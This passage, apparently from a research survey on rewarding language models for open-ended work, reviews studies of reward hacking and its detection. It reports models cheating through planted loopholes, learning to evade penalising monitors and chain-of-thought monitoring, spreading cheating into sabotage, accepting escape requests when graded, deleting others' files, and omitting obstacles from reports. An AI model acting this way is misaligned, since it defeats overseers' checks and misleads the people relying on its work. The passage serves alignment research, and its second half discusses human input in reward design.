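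The test favored the agent in some ways. Each run had only one planted bias, which left a pattern that a program could count. Invented statistics differ from one answer to the next, so they would be harder to find. All six runs in the comparison contained gaming, so the results do not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The clean judge was also a language model, with biases of its own that nobody had measured.

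### Planting a loophole in the task

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, put the flaw in the task instead of the judge. They had language models play text games such as Wordle with access to a simulated file system. Some files offered a way to cheat, for example by containing the solution or revealing a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, a model could read or alter its opponent's instructions. A program recorded every use of these loopholes, so no person or judge had to interpret what the model had done.

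Roth and colleagues tested 12 finished models in sessions of three games. The share of sessions with at least one hack, averaged over the four loopholes, ranged from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's behaviour with one loophole poorly predicted its behaviour with another. For example, GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited a bug in 28 percent of sessions. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60 percent of sessions.

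Models usually cheated more when the games were harder. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. In longer sessions of Wordle, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. Some models found the loophole only after several games, so a short test may underestimate the problem.

Recording the hacks takes little work, but someone has to think of each loophole and build it. The program also counts opening the solution file as a hack even if the model doesn't use what it reads. For open-ended tasks, a developer could leave a copy of the rubric in the file system and record whether the model opens it. This would detect only one kind of gaming. It would miss a model that pads its essays or flatters the reader, because neither requires opening the file.

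### When the check becomes part of the reward

A developer who can detect gaming will naturally want to penalise it. If $m$ is 1 when a monitor flags an answer and 0 otherwise, the new reward is

$$R' = R - \lambda m$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. The monitor is now part of the proxy, so the policy can avoid the penalty either by no longer gaming the reward or by gaming it in ways the monitor misses. The self-internalization gap would have the same problem. A policy that ignored the rubric in its instructions would write the same answers with and without it, and its gap would be zero. Rewarding a small gap could therefore teach the policy to ignore its instructions.

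Wong and colleagues studied such penalties in November 2026. Monitors that had been accurate before training often failed during it, because the policy learned to avoid them. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes worked better than real ones of similar accuracy, since random mistakes have no pattern to exploit. Light penalties did not stop the gaming, but under heavy ones the policy could learn mainly to avoid the monitor.

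Two of the three tasks resemble open-ended work. In the first, patients asked medical questions and suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The policy got full reward for agreeing with a physician's answer and half the reward for agreeing with a mistaken patient, and it learned to agree with the patient. In the second, the policy wrote short biographies for a reward that combined the number of facts, their accuracy and overall quality. It learned to add more facts, many of them invented.

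Simple monitors helped little or not at all in most cases. Wong and colleagues then made the monitors more sensitive, used easier training questions and, for one kind of monitor, switched to a stronger language model. These changes reduced agreement with mistaken patients to about the level of a policy trained without the loophole. In the biographies, the monitor with the stronger language model prevented nearly all the additional fabrication, but a monitor based on the policy's internal activity still helped little. The researchers knew each loophole in advance and could measure how often the policy used it. A developer who does not know what to look for would find it harder to choose a monitor or tell whether it was working.

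The same risk applies to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. This reasoning can reveal gaming that isn't visible in the answer. But Wong and colleagues note, citing earlier research, that if a monitor penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out and continue gaming the reward. In September 2026, OpenAI said that it doesn't show its graders the chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

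This may not be enough to keep the reasoning informative. Other work that Wong and colleagues cite suggests that grading only the outputs can also obscure it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

### What undetected gaming can teach a model

Developers who miss gaming will overestimate how good their model is. The gaming may also affect how the model behaves on other tasks. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on documents about ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks from the company's own training, where those tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it misbehaved more on all six of their tests, including by cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging code. Misbehavior did not increase in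 a comparison run that discouraged cheating on the same tasks.

How a model interprets cheating seems to affect whether it misbehaves more widely. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the wider misconduct largely disappeared when the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, although the model still learned to cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether documents could have the same effect. The model was trained on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, and then on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by ending the program early or copying the expected results. The documents did not prevent the wider misalignment.

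In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more reassuring result. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, they trained a version of Claude, called Hacker Opus, on the most flawed training environments they could find. It readily cheated in a reconstruction of the test that had led OpenAI's agents to break into the AI company Hugging Face. But in tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

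It is unclear why the misconduct spread more widely in one experiment than in the other. The models and training tasks differed, and MacDiarmid and colleagues had taught their model about the tricks beforehand. Wong and colleagues warn that such preparation may limit how far the results apply elsewhere. The findings also overlap somewhat, since after ordinary safety training the model in the 2025 study behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved as an agent.

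Misconduct that stays within graded settings may still cause harm, because models are also graded in real use. A company's programming agent often works with visible tests, and a model that writes reports may know that another model will check them. Hacker Opus shows that a model can accept a request it normally refuses when a grade is involved.

### From programming to essays and advice

These experiments mostly used programming tasks, so any conclusion about open-ended rewards is an inference. A model that makes a program exit before its tests run has clearly broken the rules, and it may learn that breaking rules gets rewarded. Adding three unnecessary paragraphs to an essay breaks no rule, so training a model on such essays may do less to encourage sabotage or deception.

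On the other hand, the habits may spread more easily. Astral Codex Ten describes a suggestion by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that models treat automated tests and rubric judges differently. A model can hack a test but can only flatter or manipulate a judge, and it may treat people more like the judge. If so, a model that learns to impress a judge with padding and false confidence would probably use the same methods on readers.

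The blog also describes a theory by the writer Nostalgebraist, who distinguishes quick habits from planned actions. A model acquires a habit such as clickbait phrasing in training and keeps it in ordinary use, even if the user objects. An elaborate, planned attack on a grader makes sense only when a grader is present. Nostalgebraist bases this theory on everyday use of the models, not on an experiment, but it is relevant here because most gaming of open-ended rewards consists of quick habits.

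CHERRL offers some direct evidence that the damage extends beyond the training task. After training on health questions, the self-praising policy scored 3.3 on WritingBench, a test of general writing, compared with 4.1 for the policy trained with the clean judge. The policies trained with the other two planted biases scored almost the same as the clean-judge policy. WritingBench measures writing quality, so it cannot show whether the self-praising policy also became more willing to deceive or cause harm.

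### How often released models cheat

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often finished models cheat when they work as agents on ordinary tasks. Its researchers ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which they cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant ran five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using.

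One rate in the table comes from Gray Swan's page. The other three come from UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which repeats them from TechCrunch.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

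According to UA.News, OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. (Gray Swan's announcement (2026) gives a range of 0.7 to 9.5 percent for five of the two companies' models, which does not quite match 0.8 percent as the lowest rate.) Rates can also differ greatly within one company, as they do for the two Gemini models. Small differences mean little, because a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would have a rate of 4 percent. But no single scenario could explain the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent.

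The results show that frequent cheating is not inevitable in current models. But Gray Swan tests only the finished models, so the results can't establish which training methods prevent cheating. The company also keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the 25 scenarios are typical.

The scenarios also provide little evidence about essays and advice. A tester can count how often an agent deletes another team's file, but padding and overconfidence in an answer are matters of degree. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by thezvi, the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A model with a very low rate of cheating could still mislead in this subtler way.

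The same report says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a safety test, Gray Swan's rate will be lower than the rate in everyday use. The error could also go the other way, since Hacker Opus behaved worse when it expected a grade.

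## How much human judgement is still needed?

A developer can now train a model on essays or advice without anyone grading an output, but people still write the questions, many of the reference answers and the final tests. Some researchers think models judge well enough that people don't need to take part in training. Others think training still relies heavily on human judgement, in places where it is harder to notice and check.

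### The case for leaving people out

Model judges cost far less than human ones, and machine-written criteria have come close to human-written ones in comparisons. Gunjal and colleagues got slightly better results from model-written rubrics than from human-written ones, provided the model had a reference answer. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated rubrics for 60 tasks that AI agents carry out, such as using websites. On a scale from 1 to 5, the machine-written rubrics scored between 4.1 and 4.3 for relevance, lack of overlap and completeness, 0.2 to 0.4 points below rubrics that experts had designed. The expert-designed rubrics were better mainly in unusual cases, such as a website that limits how often an agent can make requests.

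Machine-written rubrics also work as rewards. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes training three small models on 2,000 user questions with rubrics from several automatic methods. Every method improved the models' scores, and the best raised Qwen2.5-3B's win rate by 56 percent of its original value on a test that corrects for length. However, a language model judges that test too.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* offers a closer comparison, between two robotics methods that differ in a single setting. In both, a language model writes a reward as computer code, a policy trains on it, and feedback guides the next version. ERA-S picks the best version using the benchmark's own reward, while ERA-U uses ratings of the robot's success from a model that watches it. Over 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second, ahead of nearly every earlier method that used the benchmark's score.

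Supporters can accept that such systems still depend on people. A model learns human standards from its training text, and Internal Coherence Maximization tries to draw them out without new labels. The cost of training depends on whether each new output needs a new human judgement. People write a rubric or a book once, and a program can then use it to score five million answers.

### Where human judgement is harder to see

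Critics can reply that an old judgement may be wrong, and that nobody checks it if the method is considered label-free. If the people whose comparisons trained a judge preferred longer answers, the judge may pass that preference on to every policy it rewards.

*Autorubric* (2026) used a model judge for every reward, at a total cost of about $12 for 50 training steps, but it still relied on human judgement. The prompts came with about 3,000 criteria that experts had curated. The researchers also tested ten versions of the model on 81 prompts held back from training and reported the version with the highest score, which had risen from 0.756 to 0.795. Expert criteria therefore helped to set the rewards, choose the version and measure its gain. That gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the same 81 prompts were used to choose the version and to measure it.

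The table shows where human judgement typically enters each kind of reward.

| Human input | Judge with a rubric | Policy's own confidence | Unlabelled text and video | Reward that changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's training on human preferences | Usual, because most judges are finished chat models | No judge, but the policy may have had such training | Usually none | Usual, for both the judge and the rubric writer |
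| Human-written reference texts | Expert answers that guide the rubric | None in the reward | The novels, papers and videos themselves | Physicians' rubrics in EvoRubrics |
| Instructions behind the rubric | What the criteria should cover and how much they count | No rubric, but people choose the measure | No rubric, but people choose what to hide or compare | What counts as a fault |
| Choice of prompts | Questions from real users in *RubricArmor* | Competition problems, written to have one answer | Recent novels, or videos of successful attempts | Health questions and writing tasks |
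| Settings tuned on annotated benchmarks | The version kept in *Autorubric* | Settings compared by accuracy on known answers | The weight $\lambda$ in TRIMMER | Possible whenever a benchmark decides which version to keep |
| Final evaluation | Physicians' criteria in HealthBench | Answer keys | Ratings of videos and comparisons of chapters | 60 outputs labelled to check the EvoRS audit |

Most of these inputs do not count as human labels, and they differ in how much harm they can do. A judge's preferences affect every update, whereas a final test affects the policy only if the developer uses it to choose settings. ERA-U never sees the benchmark's score while it designs a reward, but its developers chose its settings by comparing 24 versions on that score. (Its lead over the method it was based on survived when they left out the tasks they had used for this.)

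People may also notice faults that no one thought to measure. In the robotics experiments, the judging model scored videos in which the camera angle hid the result, and people discovered the problem only by watching the videos. *AdaRubric* and the robotics study both suggest that machines do well on the ordinary parts of a task and that people are most useful for the exceptions.

*MM-RLHF* (2025), which describes a set of human comparisons for models that handle images and text, similarly argues that people are particularly valuable for ambiguous questions and for answers nearly equal in quality. Such close comparisons should become more common as a policy improves and stops writing bad answers. But people disagree about subtle qualities too. In the robotics study, two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.83 on whether a robot had completed its task, but only 0.54 on whether it had moved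 naturally.

### Labelling a small share of the data

Even if some human judgement is still needed, a small amount might be enough. *TraPO* (2025) works with questions that have known answers, but labels only a small set of them. It rewards the policy for correct answers to the labelled questions and for agreement among its own answers to the rest. It uses that agreement to estimate the policy's success rate on each unlabelled question, and keeps the question only if this rate changes during training much as it does on labelled questions. With 10 percent of the questions labelled, it performed nearly as well as training with all of them labelled. *GeoMin* (2026) objects that this filter discards useful questions, because progress on a single question fluctuates.

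*DE-Venus* (2026) compared methods that use no labels with methods that use 10 percent of the labels, and the best method using 10 percent beat training on all of them. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) goes further by choosing which questions people should label. But all these labels are correct answers to checkable questions, so the results don't show how many opinions about essays would be enough.

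*RLTHF* (2025) applies the idea to open-ended text. GPT-4o first chose the better of two chat replies or summaries, and human labels then replaced its choices on a selected part of the data. Human labels on 6 percent of the chat data raised agreement with human preferences from 74.7 to 89.6 percent, removing more than half the errors. For summaries, human labels on 7 percent raised it from 78.8 to 88.0 percent. These results directly compare a few human labels with none, but the test measures agreement with people's choices, so it favors a method that uses some of them. It also doesn't show how much better a policy would write.

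### Repairing a written reward with comparisons

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* introduced Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) in October 2025. PBRR keeps the reward that a person has written and learns a correction $g$ to add to it:

1. A policy trains on the current reward.
2. A program runs this policy and a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few demonstrations, and pairs their attempts at the task.
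3. Someone picks the better attempt in each pair.
4. A neural network learns a new correction from all the comparisons so far, and the next round starts with the corrected reward.

The network minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\left[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\right] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_{\mathrm{better}})^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss for the corrected reward and $\tau$ is an attempt. $D^+$ contains the pairs that the written reward ranked correctly, and $D^-$ contains the others. The second term discourages changes where the written reward was already right. The third discourages raising the reward of the better attempt, so the correction mainly lowers the reward of the worse one.

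Suppose the reward for a boat race gives 10 points for going in circles, 8 for winning and 3 for completing half a lap. The trained policy goes in circles, while the reference policy completes half a lap. A person prefers the half lap, so the correction lowers the reward for circling to below 3. Winning now earns the most, so the next policy learns to win, although nobody compared winning with anything. Raising the reward for the half lap above 10 would also have matched the person's preference, but the next policy would then have copied the reference policy.

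The method can also get stuck. If the written reward were highest for finishing last, a person would still prefer that to completing half a lap. The written reward would already rank the two the same way, so PBRR would not correct it, and the policy would never learn to win. A variant addresses this by comparing other policies whenever comparing the usual two would provide too little information. The paper proves that if the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, the variant's total shortfall from the best policy grows only with about the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The main experiments used the simpler version described here, which has a weaker guarantee. If the comparisons are error-free and several other assumptions hold, a policy that has stopped changing is at least as good as the reference.

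The researchers tested PBRR in four simulations whose written rewards had known faults.

| Task | What the policy learned from the written reward | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | To keep strict lockdowns when infections were low | 6,241 |
| Giving insulin to a diabetes patient | To save money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Merging cars onto a highway | To block the on-ramp so that cars already on the highway stayed fast | 361 |
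| Watering tomatoes | To stand at a sprinkler that made dry tomatoes look watered | 361 |

After two rounds, PBRR beat every alternative on three tasks and matched the best one on the traffic task. By the end, it had matched or beaten all of them on every task. One alternative learned a reward entirely from comparisons. After about 1,800 comparisons, it still rewarded the agent for standing by a tomato, so the agent stayed at one tomato instead of watering the rest.

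Another alternative used no comparisons and trained on the written reward while keeping the policy close to a reference policy, so it directly tested whether limiting optimisation can replace human judgement. PBRR did better, even though the researchers used the true reward to choose the best kind and strength of limit for this alternative. But the reference policies were poor, so staying close to them ruled out good behaviour. A language model is often a much better starting point.

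A program, not a person, generated these comparisons from the true reward, with some random errors, because expert judgements would have cost too much. The pandemic task used 6,241 comparisons per round, which would be a lot of work for people. PBRR did worse on the tomato task when the researchers doubled the noise, which would make a comparison that was right 90 percent of the time right only 75 percent of the time. It failed on that task when the original reward was random, so it needs a reward that is at least partly right. On the insulin task, training on the repaired reward for much longer made the policy worse.

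The PBRR experiments included no language models. For health advice, people could compare the current policy's answers with the original model's, and PBRR could lower the reward for padding whenever they preferred the original answer. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of models made almost the same comparison and preferred the original answers, a preference PBRR could have used to correct the reward.

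### A rubric from a hundred graded examples

Bansal, Amer and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard used far fewer human judgements in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026). They trained a small model to rewrite questions so that a search system finds passages containing the answer. Experts first graded about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2 and explained their grades. The explanations became a rubric with four criteria, which a frozen judge also scores from 0 to 2.

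The criteria are keeping the question's meaning (weight 0.35), naming the important people, places or dates (0.25), being specific (0.25), and being a clean single line (0.15). A rewrite with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 2 earns 0.35 + 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.15, or 0.75. The full reward is

$$R = a\,R_{\mathrm{retrieval}} + (1-a)\,R_{\mathrm{expert}}$$

where $R_{\mathrm{retrieval}}$ mainly measures how high the answer appears in the search results. The table gives results for about 9,000 test questions, with $a = 0.85$ for the combined reward.

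| Reward | Answer in the top three results | Groups with differing rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 71.9% | – |
| Hit or miss | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| Graded retrieval score | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Graded retrieval score and expert rubric | 74.0% | 44.6% |

The last two rows are a fair comparison of training with and without the rubric. The rubric hardly changed how many groups GRPO could learn from, so the improvement probably came from what the criteria measured. Two outside judges that didn't use the rubric also rated the rubric-trained model's answers slightly higher, at 0.755 compared with 0.743. The rubric also made the policy less dependent on the exact search target. Without it, a model trained to get answers into the top ten did 3.0 points worse on the top three than a model trained for the top three, compared with a loss of at most 0.4 points when the rubric was used.

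However, Bansal and colleagues did not test a rubric written by a language model. The four criteria are fairly obvious, and a model might have proposed them unaided, so the experiment shows that a rubric helped but not that the experts did. The questions also came from a public general-knowledge collection, where experts have less to add than they would on financial regulations. Bansal and colleagues used the same 100 graded examples to guide the judge and to check it, which makes the check less independent. The method also still depends on an answer key, because the retrieval score needs a known answer to every training question.

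### Asking people about trade-offs

People can also help before there are any outputs to grade. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) derives the reward in three steps, starting from what people want.

First, someone lists the aims of a task and keeps asking why each matters. A driver may want to avoid traffic to save time, so trip duration becomes a candidate for the reward. Second, an algorithm removes redundant measures. If distance and speed fully determine a trip's duration, measuring those two is enough. Given a diagram of these causes and the cost of each measurement, the algorithm finds the cheapest set that covers every aim.

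Third, people answer questions about invented alternatives, and the answers determine the weights. Would you accept a reply with 100 more words if it named one more warning sign? If $q$ is the difference between the two alternatives, each answer rules out part of the remaining range of weights $w$ and leaves

$$\{w : s\,q^\top w \ge 0\}$$

where $s$ is 1 or −1 depending on the choice. With two terms there is only one trade-off to find, and ten questions that each halve the range narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. For $n$ terms, the number of questions grows as $O(n \log \kappa)$, where $\kappa$ increases with the precision required. Twenty criteria would therefore need somewhat more than ten times as many questions as two, however many answers the policy later writes.

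These questions take little effort to answer because nobody has to read a finished essay, but mistakes are hard to detect. Every question splits the weights that are still possible, so either answer is consistent with all the previous ones. A careless answer may rule out the true weights, and no later answer will reveal the error. The reward is also a weighted sum, so a good explanation can make up for a dangerous recommendation, as in the wrong-dose example.

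Shi and Knox suggest that rewards based on people's real aims should reduce gaming. They report no experiments, so it is unknown whether their questions would produce a better reward than a language model's own choice of criteria and weights.

### Varying the number of human judgements

*RLTHF* comes closest to measuring how much human input an open-ended reward needs, but it measures agreement with people's preferences rather than the quality of a policy's writing. A better experiment would train the same model on the same health questions with 0, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 human judgements, using the same amount of compute for each run and repeating each run several times. Researchers would fix every setting beforehand without using an annotated benchmark, because choosing settings with one would make even the zero-judgement run depend on human judgements.

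The judgements could be comparisons between the current policy's answers and the original model's, as in PBRR. In separate runs, experts could spend the same number of hours writing or correcting criteria. Hours are a fairer measure than the number of judgements because a hundred comparisons may take less time than writing one good rubric. Doctors who had not contributed to the reward would then compare the final answers without knowing which run produced them.

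The run with zero judgements should have two versions, one with an ordinary chat model as judge and the other with a model of the same size that had never trained on human preferences. A large gap between them would suggest that the usual label-free reward depends heavily on people having compared answers years earlier. If both did as well as the run with 10,000 judgements, developers could do without human judgements for that task. If quality rose sharply with the first 100 judgements and then levelled off, developers would still need people, but only for a small number of judgements.
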